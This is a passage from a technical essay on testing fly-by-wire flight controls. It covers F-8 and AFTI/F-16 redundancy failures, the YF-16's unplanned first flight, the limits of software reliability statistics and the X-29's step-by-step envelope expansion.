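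Ground testing of the complete system lasted seven months and led to two major hardware changes. The Apollo equipment was sending too much noise to the actuators, so engineers added smoothing filters, but these lowered the highest frequency the pitch actuator could follow from 6 cycles a second to 2.5. In the backup system, engineers replaced analogue integrators, whose output drifted, with digital ones.

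The second phase of the programme used three digital computers instead of one. Jarvis and Szalai's *Ground and Flight Test Experience with a Triply Redundant Digital Fly-by-Wire Control* describes how that phase's qualification testing was divided between the iron bird and the aircraft.

| Type of test | Iron bird | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Software verification | 98% | 2% |
| Demonstrating the effects of failures | 90% | 10% |
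| System integration | 75% | 25% |
| Ground resonance | 0% | 100% |

The 2 percent of the software work done on the aircraft consisted of preflight tests. Ground resonance tests, which check how the control system and the vibrating structure affect each other, needed the real airframe. These figures measure where the team did its testing, and the method that received 98 percent of the effort did not necessarily find 98 percent of the faults.

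The effort was much larger than the team had expected. Getting the system ready for its first flight took almost a year and 1,750 hours of operation. If the second phase's flights were about as long as those of the first, its first 80 missions totaled little more than 100 hours in the air. Most of the changes came after engineers first connected all the subsystems, which revealed effects that nobody could have identified from the separate parts. The team also lacked good tools for monitoring several computers running at once. Running computers this way later caused trouble in flight for the AFTI/F-16 research aircraft.

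Nobody found a programming error during the first phase's flights, but in the second phase, errors appeared after the team had cleared the system to fly. None ended a mission early, though Jarvis and Szalai acknowledge that one could have under the wrong sequence of events.

### How flight compared with prediction

In *Flight Test Experience with the F-8 Digital Fly-by-Wire System*, Kenneth Szalai, the programme's research engineer, compared the first phase's flight results with calculations from sampled-data theory, the form of feedback theory for computers that read their inputs at intervals. The two agreed well on the damping of the pitching motion and of the Dutch roll, a combined yawing and rolling oscillation. At low gains, the feedback had less effect than predicted because friction in the actuators and coarse measurements of rotation kept the surfaces from responding to small movements.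 The aircraft also took about 0.05 seconds longer than predicted to build up roll speed, partly because the calculation assumed an instantaneous stick movement, which pilots could not make.

The team also tested the limit of stability in flight by raising the pitch feedback gain until one part of the motion was close to neutral stability. The gain at which this happened agreed well with the calculation. This is better evidence than a comparison at gains well below the limit, where a model can be wrong about the stability margin and still predict a pleasant response. But pilots could fly the F-8C without any help from the computer, so the agreement is weaker evidence about aircraft that diverge in a fifth of a second.

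Analysis and simulation agreed so closely on the feedback loops that the team spent relatively little of its verification time on them and most of it on switching between modes and the effects of failures.

One mismatch in that kind of logic still reached flight. The digital system checked the pilot's trim button every 90 milliseconds, but the backup responded only after the pilot had held it for about 175 milliseconds. A tap between those lengths changed the digital system's trim but not the backup's. After long periods on the backup with many trim inputs, the two systems disagreed substantially. Each missed tap in pitch equaled about 0.11 degrees of tail movement, so 27 in the same direction would have added up to 3 degrees, the disagreement at which the logic blocked a return to the digital system. The engineers had both timings in their designs and could have calculated the mismatch.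 They changed the pilots' procedure and monitored the data from the ground rather than add a connection between the two systems, which could have created new ways to fail.

The coarse stick signal found on the rig also appeared in flight. Engineers had treated it mainly as a problem for the actuators, but pilots could feel it. At 365 knots, a smooth pull produced a series of thumps, and pilots began to notice the steps when they reached about 0.15 to 0.2 g. A cockpit on a hangar floor cannot produce those accelerations, so the rig could not show how much the steps would matter to pilots. Engineers reshaped the relation between stick and tail to make the steps finer near the centre, which satisfied pilots up to about 400 knots. But the steps became coarser when the stick was far back, which spoiled gunsight tracking so badly that even the feedback modes did little to improve it.

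### The YF-16's unplanned first flight

The YF-16, the prototype of the F-16 fighter, demonstrated this limit more dangerously. Its pilot steered with a side stick that barely moved and instead measured the force applied to it. Engineers had used ground simulators to set how strongly the aircraft should respond to that force.

On 20 January 1974, test pilot Phil Oestricher took the YF-16 on a high-speed taxi run at Edwards Air Force Base in California, with no takeoff planned. As the aircraft sped up and its wings began to carry its weight, it started to roll from side to side. Oestricher tried to level the wings, but his corrections made the rolling worse. It went on for about 15 seconds. A fin of the missile on the left wingtip scraped the ground, followed by the right half of the tail, and the aircraft began to veer off the runway.

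Oestricher decided that taking off was safer than trying to stop. He took off, flew for six minutes and landed safely. The damage was slight. Engineers reduced the roll sensitivity, and the official first flight took place on 2 February.

The fault did little harm for one of its kind, though that owed a good deal to the pilot and to luck. There were other ways to find it. Neal and Smith had published results from an in-flight simulator in 1970. Tomayko records that the F-8 flew with a prototype of the side stick planned for the F-16. NASA's first series of F-8 flights, which ended in November 1973, included trials of a force-sensing side stick whose pitch response the pilot could adjust from the cockpit. The F-8 had its own roll response, so its settings would not have transferred directly to the YF-16, but pilots could have compared a range of sensitivities with real motion and well above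 the ground.

### Why pilots accept too much sensitivity on the ground

A small model shows how a setting can seem fine in a simulator and then cause an oscillation on the runway. Let φ be the angle by which the wings are off level. Let k be how hard the pilot pushes the stick for each degree of error, K how fast the aircraft rolls for each unit of push, and τ the combined delay of pilot and aircraft. Then

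dφ/dt = −K·k·φ(t − τ).

The swings die away if K·k is less than π/(2τ) and grow if it is more. At the boundary, one full swing takes 4τ. For a combined delay τ of 0.3 seconds, the limit is about 5.2 per second, and a full swing at that limit lasts 1.2 seconds.

Only the product of the aircraft's sensitivity, K, and the pilot's urgency, k, matters here, so doubling either has the same effect. Suppose a pilot in a simulator works gently enough that the product is 2. The aircraft seems responsive and is well short of oscillating. On a real runway, with a wingtip close to the ground, the same pilot pushes three times as hard, so the product rises to 6 and the oscillations grow. If the engineers had halved K, the product would have been 3.

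Pilots have less reason to push hard in a simulator, because nobody gets hurt. The tasks may also be too gentle. Szalai found that close formation flying exposed deficiencies that often went unnoticed when the pilot did not have to hold position so tightly. In the second phase of the F-8 programme, after nearly a year of ground verification, pilots doing this sort of task found the roll control extremely sensitive around the centre of the stick. Engineers had to refine the control laws.

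Fixed simulators also lack motion. In the air, an abrupt roll throws the pilot's body sideways, but in a fixed simulator it only tilts the picture quickly, which can pass for a pleasantly crisp response. But a pilot who feels the roll begin may correct it sooner than one who has to wait for the picture to change. That shortens τ, so the lack of motion can also make a simulator harder to fly than the aircraft. Engineers therefore can't apply one standard correction to every setting that comes from a simulator.

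The VAAC Harrier was a British research jump jet with experimental fly-by-wire controls in the rear cockpit and a safety pilot in the front. Its ground simulation lacked the noise of the real sensors and the cues a pilot gets from rolling, and both omissions make high gains look better than they are. Feedback multiplies sensor noise by the same gain as the signal, so a setting that gives a quick, clean response in a noiseless simulation may shake the control surfaces in flight.

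When the F-8 rotated faster than 4.4 degrees a second, its measured rate carried a random error of 2.74 degrees a second peak to peak. With a feedback gain of half a degree of surface for each degree a second, that error would move the surface back and forth by almost 1.4 degrees before any filtering. In the F-8's most elaborate pitch mode, engineers could not use the gain they had chosen in the preliminary design, because noise from the Apollo equipment would have reached the tail. At the lower gain they had to accept, pilots noticed that the aircraft drifted for several seconds after an input at 250 knots.

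### Using simulators to assess a design

The NATO task group that looked for a link between design methods and past problems concluded from such experience that engineers should use simulators to assess a design but never to set its gains. The gains should come from calculation and flying-qualities criteria, and pilots can then use the simulator to look for faults in the design. Engineers should be suspicious if the pilots ask for more sensitivity.

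The F-8 team didn't follow this rule strictly. It adjusted actuator gains and failure-detection thresholds on the iron bird, which seems reasonable because those settings depend mainly on hardware that the rig contained. The rule makes most sense for gains that depend on what a pilot feels and fears. The F-8 team took its starting values for these from simulation too, but it put the critical ones on cockpit switches with higher and lower alternatives. On the first flight, Krier found the pitch control too sensitive at 300 knots and had reduced it by 10 percent within 13 minutes of take-off. He tried three settings in all, and two and a half minutes before touchdown he went back to the original. The simulated value had been good enough for landing, but a wrong value would have mattered much less because he could change it in flight.

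Piloted simulation could find faults that analysis could not, because pilots came up with combinations of inputs that no engineer had imagined. There are too many combinations to test them all. If a pilot can hold the stick forward, back or centred, and also left, right or centred, with the same three choices for the pedals, there are 27 combinations at any moment. A sequence of five such moments has about 14 million versions. At ten seconds each, a rig with real hardware would have to run continuously for four and a half years to test them, even without counting the throttle, partial inputs and every possible failure. An experienced pilot who is trying to upset the aircraft can search these possibilities far better than is possible with a fixed list of test cases, and a mistake in the simulator requires only a reset.

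In-flight simulation came closer to removing the weakness that the YF-16 had exposed. The YF-22 prototype had crashed in 1992, and pilots flew an in-flight simulation of the F-22 before its first flight in September 1997. They could feel the accelerations that a ground simulator leaves out, and they had real reasons to be careful, though a safety pilot was ready to take over. But the computer in the simulating aircraft still relies on wind-tunnel data and calculations to reproduce the new aircraft's behaviour. If those are wrong, the simulation will behave differently from the real aircraft, however realistic the motion feels.

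## What redundancy and software testing could demonstrate

Ground rigs exposed many design faults before flight, but parts also break in service, and an unstable aircraft cannot be kept under control while a computer restarts. At the X-29's worst doubling time, a half-second outage would make a disturbance 12 times larger. A failing computer can also drive a control surface to full deflection, which is worse than leaving it still. The spare computers must therefore already be running and be able to override a bad command within about a tenth of a second.

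### How the channels vote

With three channels, each computer compares its values with those of the other two. If one value differs from both of the others by more than a set threshold for several cycles, the logic rejects it and uses the other two. The threshold must be loose enough that a little noise doesn't cause the logic to reject a healthy channel, but tight enough to keep a bad command from reaching the control surfaces.

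Comparing two channels can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. With four channels, three remain after the first failure, and if one of those fails, the other two can outvote it. *Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System* (Mackall, 1988) reports that earlier systems needed at least four channels to keep working after any two failures. The paper describes the AFTI/F-16, a modified fighter that NASA, the US Air Force and the Navy used for research, whose designers tried to do the same with three channels. When two channels disagreed, each computer tested itself, and the software used information about the wiring to work out which part had failed.

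The case for redundancy rests on multiplying small probabilities. If each channel has a chance q of failing in a given hour, and channels fail independently, the chance that two of three channels fail in the same hour is about 3q². The AFTI/F-16's designers predicted one failure per computer every 1,200 hours, which makes 3q² about two in a million. If the system survives 95 percent of second failures, as its specification required, the risk of losing control falls to about one in ten million per hour, which is also the figure set in the specification.

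The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the software always recognises them. Mackall (1983), in *AFTI/F-16 Digital Flight Control System Experience*, pointed out that the hardware figures could be no more reliable than the fault-detection software, whose reliability the programme could judge only indirectly, from tests.

### Three computers on three clocks

The AFTI/F-16 was slightly unstable in pitch at subsonic speeds, and every flight mode relied on pitch feedback. Its three computers each repeated the control calculations 64 times a second, but they did not start their cycles together. The contractor, General Dynamics, believed that synchronising them would create a single point at which lightning or electromagnetic interference could disable all three.

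Unsynchronised computers read the same sensor at slightly different moments. The designers assumed a worst case in which a pilot went from no stick force to full force in a tenth of a second. At that rate, two readings one cycle apart differ by almost 16 percent of full scale. The designers sampled the sensors four times per cycle, which cut the difference to under 4 percent.

Each computer averaged the three readings and fed the result to its control law, whose high gains could magnify whatever difference was left. At the output, the monitor rejected a command that differed from the others by 15 percent of full travel for four cycles, or about 62 milliseconds. Suppose that an input changes at a rate r, that the readings are s seconds apart, and that the control law multiplies its input by G. The commands then differ by at most

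G·r·s.

When r·s is 3.9 percent, a gain above about 3.8 can set off a false alarm in a healthy system, even without sensor noise.

To avoid false alarms, engineers reduced some gains and raised the threshold during fast surface movements. But even the basic 15 percent threshold allowed a faulty command to move the tail by 3.75 degrees before the monitor rejected it. At high speed and low altitude, that would jolt the aircraft by more than 3 g, well beyond the specified limit. The actuators also checked for disagreement, so all three channels used channel B's command as long as nothing had failed, which meant that channel B alone controlled the aircraft while any differences stayed within the thresholds.

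### What the ground tests caught

Testing the software took a year longer than planned. The team had expected it to be nearly free of errors when its programmers released it for testing. Before the first flight, the team went through 14 software releases and more than 600 change notices, and it never ran the full set of tests on any single release.

Engineers learned the most from tests in which they deliberately caused failures. Using the flight computers and a simulated aircraft, they cut the power, disconnected sensors and made components fail in pairs. In five months they found more than 40 discrepancies. A loss of power to one computer or the failure of one converter could shut down all three digital channels and leave the aircraft on its analogue backup. If two pitch-rate signals failed on the landing approach, the simulated aircraft pitched down uncontrollably.

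The designers had already analysed these failures on paper, but Mackall concluded that such analysis was no substitute for the tests. As on the F-8's iron bird, much of the trouble appeared only when engineers joined separately designed parts. The specification contained 40 requirements for flying qualities but only one for fault tolerance, so the testers sometimes had to decide how the system should respond to a failure before they could say whether it had done so.

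Another ground test exposed a fault that could have destroyed the aircraft. If the digital system lost its pitch-rate signals, it was supposed to switch to a control law that did not need them. Depending on the computers' relative timing, it could instead switch to the analogue backup, which could not control the aircraft without a pitch-rate signal. The engineers fixed the fault before the first flight.

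### What went wrong in flight

The aircraft flew 118 times in 1982 and 1983, for a total of about 175 hours. Mackall lists 15 kinds of failure indication that occurred on those flights, some of them repeatedly.

| Cause | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions between separately designed parts | 9 | Channels chose different paths through the control law |
| Unknown or not repeatable | 3 | One channel dropped out during refuelling |
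| Design of a cockpit switch | 1 | A switch signal appeared to fail when the pilot used it |
| Dissimilar angle-of-attack sensors | 1 | The sensors disagreed in another aircraft's wake |
| Broken part | 1 | A connector had loose contacts |

The hardware failed less often than predicted. Over 6,200 hours of ground running, the three computers had three documented failures in total, or one per 6,200 computer-hours. At that rate, two independent failures in the same hour should occur about once in 13 million hours. On flight 44, two channels appeared to fail at once, although nothing had broken.

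Mackall's account of flight 44 gives this sequence:

1. The pilot was flying at 170 knots with full rudder pedal, in one of the aircraft's special combat modes.
2. Those modes faded out the pedal command below 170 knots. Sensor noise and the computers' different timing produced airspeed readings 3 knots apart, so each channel let through a different share of the command.
3. Each channel used its share as the starting value of an integrator, a part of the control law that adds up its input over time. The channels' commands to the canards then drifted apart.
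4. The differences exceeded the threshold, and each channel classed the other two as failed.
5. The aircraft should then have switched to its analogue backup. It did not, because the designers had ruled out two simultaneous failures as impossible and the logic made no provision for them.
6. The pilot could not reset the system, and landed safely with one digital channel in control.

*Design Implications From AFTI/F-16 Flight Test* (Ishmael, Regenie and Mackall, 1984) describes what appears to be the same event. One channel was sending data to the cockpit displays while another was receiving the pilot's requests, so the pilot could not tell what state the system was in.

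A wider threshold would not have fixed this, because the bound G·r·s applies only when a small difference in the input makes a proportionate difference in the output. An integrator can make a small, lasting difference keep growing, and a software switch can put channels whose inputs differ by one knot on different control laws. The remedy was to have the channels vote on the position of each switch, so that all three followed the same path.

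The system had already reported single-channel failures on flights 23 and 28, and some of the team worried that timing differences might eventually disable several channels at once. The programme accepted that risk and continued flying.

Other incidents began outside the flight computers. On flight 15, the weapons management system malfunctioned and requested a change of flight mode 50 times a second. The flight computers made five changes a second, which felt to the pilot like rough air. Engineers on the ground recognised the problem, and the pilot switched the weapons system off. Later simulation showed that if the pilot had been manoeuvring, all the digital channels would have dropped out. The path for mode requests had no duplicate, which had worried engineers during design.

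On flight 36, the aircraft went out of control for about three seconds after a full rudder input, because the simulator's aerodynamic data were wrong at large sideslip angles. As the aircraft yawed, the fuselage shielded an air-data probe, and the channels calculated different gains. Later analysis showed that in other parts of the flight envelope, a fault in this probe could have disabled the whole digital system.

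Even relays added for protection caused an incident. They were meant to disconnect the emergency generator if its voltage rose too high. When a pilot started the emergency power unit with the engine turning fast, the voltage peaked at 36 volts and the relays, set at 35, cut off the normal supply as well. The flight computers ran on batteries with about 30 minutes of power, and the pilot abandoned the mission and landed. Every component had worked within its specification, and the earlier ground tests had used lower engine speeds.

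### Why ground qualification missed these faults

The ground team had tested flight 44's control modes for months and the fading of the rudder command many times. But the team did not control or record the timing between the computers, and its simulated sensors lacked realistic noise. In these tests, the three airspeed readings never differed enough to cause trouble.

Testing every combination was impractical. A complete set of double failures came to nearly 1,000 cases, and there were eight control modes. If each of two computers could lag the third by up to one cycle, in steps of a millisecond, there were also about 256 timing patterns. Multiplying these gives more than two million tests. At one minute per test, they would take almost four years of continuous running and cover only one speed, one altitude and one pilot input. Mackall estimated that conventional testing of all the conditions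 would take a decade.

More targeted testing could still have helped. Mackall noted that adding noise and offsets to simulated sensor readings was easy. Engineers could also have analysed which switches and integrators might turn a small disagreement between channels into a large one, and then tested the aircraft close to those switching points. They had known since the design stage that unsynchronised sampling made the channels differ, but they lacked a systematic way to trace the effects of those differences.

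Simulator tests could still miss a fault when engineers knew where to look. After a false failure in the roll control, engineers changed the software so that the channels would vote on the switch responsible. The change passed extensive simulator tests, but the false failure recurred when a pilot repeated the manoeuvre in flight. The software took the vote correctly, but each channel then kept using its own unvoted value. Of the errors the programme found in flight, this was the only one in which the software departed from its specification.

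### The arithmetic of very rare failures

By convention, designers of civil airliners aim for less than one catastrophic failure of a system in a billion flight hours. Suppose failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below λ, a test must run without failure until that chance drops to 5 percent:

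e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ.

For λ = 10⁻⁹, that is about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. A fleet of 6,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 170 years. Demonstrating the AFTI/F-16's target of one loss in ten million hours would have taken 30 million hours without a loss. Its 175 hours showed only that the rate was probably below one in 58 hours, and even that conclusion treats 13 successive software releases as the same program.

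Running many simulators in parallel would shorten the testing, but simulated hours are useful evidence only if the inputs resemble those of real flight. The AFTI/F-16's rigs could have run indefinitely without reproducing flight 44 if the simulated airspeed sensors had no noise.

The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method could establish reliability at such levels. They found that even reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate at which testers find faults, required far too much testing.

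Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), by asking how far evidence should change a person's beliefs. Suppose that someone starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats all values as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is

t / (t + s).

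A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For 95 percent confidence that it will run for the next 1,000 hours, it must already have run for 19,000 without failing. Someone who had more confidence in the program before testing, perhaps because of the quality of its design, can justify a stronger claim. But to justify a failure probability of one in a billion after a few thousand hours of testing, that person must have been nearly certain before the tests began.

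Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* described the reliability levels that science can justify as relatively modest. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) showed that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, and warned that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Even a modest result, such as a demonstrated rate of one failure in 10,000 hours, may be ample for a system with a good backup, though that rate is far too high for the only system keeping an unstable aircraft under control.

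### Whether separately written programs fail separately

To guard against software errors that all the channels share, separate teams can write different programs to the same specification and let the programs vote. If each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail in the same hour in only about three of every ten billion hours.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that determined whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked separately from one specification, and every version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

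Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on a few of those. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 126 inputs. Programmers who had worked separately got the same difficult cases wrong, sometimes by making quite different mistakes.

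Voting still helped. A single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while a vote among three failed on about 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one. The programmers were students working on one problem, so we can't infer much about aircraft from the exact ratios, but the results do show that engineers can't calculate the failure rate of a voting system by simply multiplying the failure rates of its versions.

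In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that engineers could not practically show by experiment that two programs almost never fail together, because testing the pair would take as long as testing one extremely reliable program. They also considered the arguments that the programs fail independently too weak to justify taking independence as an axiom.

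### What engineers rely on instead

Engineers cannot measure such low failure rates, so they control how they write and check the software. The AFTI/F-16's programmers kept each unit of code under 100 lines, and a separate group tested the complete package. Current civil aviation rules go further and require developers of the most critical software to trace every requirement through to code and tests, and to show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome. The rules don't assign a failure rate to the resulting software. Following them would not by itself have prevented the failure on flight 44, because the code matched a faulty design.

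A dissimilar backup guards against an error that all the main computers share, but it is a second design that also has to work. The AFTI/F-16's designers wanted its analogue backup to be simple, and at first planned it without pitch-rate feedback. They added the feedback later, but the backup still used the same gains at every speed. One pilot who tried it at Mach 1.2 found the aircraft so unstable laterally that he went back to the digital system. Ishmael and colleagues thought the switch to the backup was the most dangerous moment, because a computer failure could trigger it at an extreme angle of attack, where the backup had no limiter to prevent a loss of control. No digital failure ever brought the backup into use, and it failed to engage on flight 44, when it should have.

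Mathematical proof can cover every input of a given kind, which no test programme can. In 2003 Astrée, an analysis tool developed by Patrick Cousot and colleagues in Paris, proved that the Airbus A340's primary flight-control software, about 132,000 lines long, contained no run-time errors, such as divisions by zero or numbers too large for the computer to store. The proof did not establish that the control laws were right or that the requirements covered every situation.

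Redundancy logic suits proof because its faults may appear in only a few of the many possible combinations of timing. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease had shown by 1982 that three channels exchanging ordinary messages cannot always agree if one is faulty and sends different values to the other two, but that four can. In the early 1990s John Rushby and Friedrich von Henke used a computer to check a published proof that a set of clocks would stay synchronised even if some failed, and they found and repaired errors in the argument. For the AFTI/F-16, a useful theorem would have been that no combination of timing and noise, within stated limits, could make one healthy channel reject another. An attempt to prove it would probably have failed at the unvoted switches, which would have shown the engineers where to look, though they would still have had to include realistic noise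 in the model.

Years of service can give engineers confidence that no test programme can, but that evidence applies only to a particular version of the software, used in familiar conditions. An alert about the Airbus A320 in November 2025 showed how quickly a change can weaken that evidence. Unlike relaxed-stability aircraft, the A320 has a naturally stable airframe. It also has two families of flight computers with different hardware and software, and pilots have some mechanical control if all the computers fail.

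On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a pilot command, and people on board were injured. The crew diverted to Tampa. In an emergency directive on 28 November, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency described the movement as limited and noted that the autopilot had stayed engaged. It listed a malfunction of an elevator aileron computer, which controls pitch and roll, as a possible contributing factor. The agency warned that, in the worst case, such a malfunction could move the elevators far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Airbus said that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls.

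About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and the agency required airlines to install an unaffected computer or software before the next passenger flight. Most aircraft needed an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours to reload, while others needed new hardware. Airbus said that by 1 December fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work.

Corruption by radiation is a random hardware fault, the kind that duplicate computers are supposed to mask. An older program was an acceptable fix, which suggests that the newer one was less tolerant of corrupted data. If so, thousands of aircraft had the same weakness at once, and the airlines could not have discovered it from their long experience with the earlier version.

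## How flight testing widened the envelope step by step

A prototype has no service record, so the test team gathers evidence about it through envelope expansion. Before each small step in speed, altitude or angle of attack, the team uses a model to predict how the aircraft will behave. It then flies the step and compares its measurements with the prediction. If the two disagree, the team corrects the model before clearing the next step.

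The X-29, whose static margin most papers on its flight tests put at −35 percent, was a hard case for this method.

### How the X-29 team chose its steps

The team ran the engine 11 times and made four taxi tests before the first flight on 14 December 1984. According to Gera, pilots also rehearsed every mission several times in the simulator while engineers simulated failures in parts of the system. In one of these sessions, the pilot had to make large, violent control inputs while engineers changed the aerodynamic values, to find handling problems that might otherwise first appear in an emergency.

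According to *Flight Test Techniques for the X-29A Aircraft* (Hicks, Cooper and Sefic, 1987), the aircraft at first stayed below Mach 0.6 and 30,000 feet. The team then revised the control software and widened the envelope, typically in steps of Mach 0.05 at subsonic speeds, 0.02 near the speed of sound and 0.1 above it.

These steps were cautious. At a fixed altitude, dynamic pressure, the pressure due to the aircraft's motion through the air, grows with the square of the speed, so going from Mach 0.90 to 0.95 raises it by about 11 percent. A control surface then produces about 11 percent more force for the same movement, which strengthens the feedback by 0.9 decibels unless the computer reduces its gain. The X-29's computer did adjust its gains, but even without that adjustment, the extra force would have used less than a third of a 3-decibel margin. Near the speed of sound, where shock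 waves can change the forces abruptly, a step of Mach 0.02 limits the increase due to dynamic pressure to about 0.4 decibels.

The team usually reached each new dynamic pressure at high altitude first, because the pressure builds up more gradually there, and then flew at the same pressure 10,000 feet lower. At each test point the pilot held the aircraft steady for a minute, rapped the stick to shake the structure, and then moved the stick back and forth faster and faster. The pilot then slowed down, usually by Mach 0.05, and tried rolls, sideslips and tight turns.

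Any of several measurements could stop the expansion.

| What engineers watched | What stopped the expansion |
|---|---|
| Pitch feedback loop | A gain margin of only 3 decibels or a phase margin of only 22.5 degrees |
| Five main structural vibrations | Frequency or damping well below prediction |
| Aircraft's response to the controls | A general loss of stability compared with prediction |
| Loads on the wing, canard, fuselage and fin | A load outside the permitted range, generally 80 percent of the design limit |

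Two of these rules depend on a prediction. Without one, engineers could not have told whether a vibration that died away in two seconds was normal or a warning sign.

### Measuring a limit without reaching it

Pilots cannot feel how much gain margin an aircraft has. The F-8 team had found their aircraft's margin by raising the gain until the motion was barely stable, but pilots could fly the F-8 without the computer. The same test would have put the X-29 at risk.

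The X-29 engineers instead compared two signals inside the control loop. Let r be the pilot's command, y the feedback signal and e = r − y the error that drives the control surfaces. At each frequency ω, the actuators, airframe and sensors together turn e into y:

Y(ω) = L(ω)·E(ω), so L(ω) = Y(ω) / E(ω).

L is the open-loop frequency response, though the loop stays closed during the measurement to keep the aircraft stable. If L equals −1 at some frequency, the feedback returns at full size and half a cycle late, and the aircraft keeps oscillating with no further input. The gain and phase margins measure how far L is from −1. If y is 0.6 times the size of e at the frequency where it lags by half a cycle, the gain could rise by a factor of 1/0.6 before L reaches −1, which is a gain margin of 4.4 decibels. If y lags by 140 degrees at the frequency where the two signals are equal in size, the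 phase margin is 40 degrees.

The pilot has to supply most of the motion for this to work. If the stick is still and only turbulence moves the aircraft, r is zero, e equals −y, and the ratio comes out as −1 whatever the true margins are. When both are present, with power P_r from the pilot's command and P_d from the gusts at a given frequency, the usual averaged estimate is

L_est = (P_r·L − P_d) / (P_r + P_d).

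Turbulence therefore pulls the estimate towards the point of instability, and the pilots flew their sweeps in smooth air.

The X-29 had no recorder on board, so it sent its measurements to the ground by radio. A computer there analysed 2,048 samples taken at 40 a second, which is about 51 seconds of flight. The slowest oscillation of interest took nearly 13 seconds per cycle, so the record covered four cycles. The ground team could clear the pilot to continue about 15 seconds after the manoeuvres ended.

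In the first months, engineers did this calculation after each flight. Gera reported that the measured margins were within 1.5 decibels and 3 degrees of the predictions. Repeated sweeps differed from one another by the same amounts, so the measurements could hardly have matched the predictions more closely. The predictions came from wind-tunnel data, and Bosworth (1992) notes in *Linearized Aerodynamic and Control Law Models of the X-29A Airplane* that the team had used the same linear model to develop the control laws. The flights therefore tested the calculations used in the design.

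When engineers had to wait until after landing for the results, they could clear only one point per flight and fly only once every two or three days. When the calculation ran during the flight, they could clear two or three points per flight and make up to four flights in a day. Sims, McCrosson and colleagues (1989) report in *X-29A Aircraft Structural Loads Flight Testing* that the long-term average was still only about two flights a week because engineering analysis and flight planning took so much time.

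*Real-Time Flight Test Analysis and Display Techniques for the X-29A Aircraft* (Hicks and Petersen, 1988) describes the agreement between predicted and measured responses as generally very close. At one flight condition, however, they differed enough that the team had to change the overall pitch gain to restore adequate stability margins. They chose the new gain from the frequency response alone, and it worked. Theory had not predicted this fault, but the engineers found it in flight by measuring a quantity from feedback theory, and they used the same theory to correct it. A pilot might not have noticed the fault until the margin was nearly gone.

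The method was simple in pitch because the control system added all its pitch feedback into one signal, but roll and yaw had several interacting loops. In *Flight-Determined Stability Analysis of Multiple-Input-Multiple-Output Control Systems*, Burken (1992) used matrix methods to measure the stability margins of these loops and compared the results with predictions.

The wing called for another indirect measurement. As a forward-swept wing bends upwards, its leading edge tends to twist up, which adds lift and bends the wing further. At a critical dynamic pressure q_D, the structure can no longer resist and the wing diverges, so nobody could look for q_D by flying up to it. In the simplest model, the twist θ grows with dynamic pressure q as

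θ = a·q / (1 − q/q_D), which rearranges to θ/q = a + θ/q_D,

where a is a constant. If engineers plot θ/q against θ, the points fall on a straight line with a slope of 1/q_D. A wing that twisted by 1 degree at 500 pounds per square foot and by 3 degrees at 1,000 would diverge at 2,000. Hicks and colleagues used this approach, which engineers call the Southwell technique, to estimate the X-29's divergence speed from flights below it. Without a theory of how the twist grows, those measurements would have given no clear idea of how near the limit was.

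### Giving up some stability for better handling

The X-29's original control laws put stability ahead of handling. An unstable aircraft needs very little control movement to start pitching, and most of its control power goes into stopping the motion. The designers were unsure of their models, so they limited how quickly the nose could accelerate to make sure the controls could stop the motion.

*A Design Procedure for the Handling Qualities Optimization of the X-29A Aircraft* (Bosworth and Cox, 1989) explains how flight data allowed the team to relax that limit. After the team had checked the models against flight data and corrected them, a computer searched for better gains at two flight conditions. It scored each set of gains by how far the aircraft would be from the ideal point on the Neal–Smith criterion. It added a penalty of 10,000 if the gain margin was below 6 decibels, the phase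 margin was below 40 degrees or the canards had to move too fast, which in effect ruled those gains out.

This retuning doubled the pitch acceleration. According to AGARD's account, it left the inner stabilising loops unchanged. But Bosworth and Cox list the gains on all three feedback signals among the values they adjusted, and they expected the stability margins to shrink slightly.

With the new gains, pilots reported that they no longer had to hold back when tracking a target, but the phase margin was much smaller than predicted. The engineers suspected the strake flaps at the rear of the fuselage, which could move at only 27 degrees a second, compared with about 105 for the canards. When these flaps reached their top speed, each of the three feedback signals changed only a little, but the control loop uses their sum, which can change much more. For example, if one signal contributes 1.0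 and another −0.8, a 5 percent increase in the larger one raises the sum by 25 percent.

The team had tested the new gains extensively in a non-linear simulation, looking specifically for dangerous rate limiting, but the simulation was not accurate enough to predict this loss. They had also seen the same sensitivity with the original gains at other flight conditions, without fully understanding it. Proceeding anyway seems inconsistent with the rule that an unexplained difference should halt the expansion. A more accurate model of the strake actuators might have exposed the problem on the ground, and the team already had reason to build one after the earlier flights.

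### Structural loads that the calculations missed

Before the flights, the main structural worry was the forward-swept wing with its composite skin. Engineers analyzed and ground-tested it extensively, and it caused no significant trouble. They had also predicted flutter that combined wing bending with pitching of the whole aircraft, but Hicks and Petersen had seen no sign of it by 1988. The surprises came from the canards and the wing flaps.

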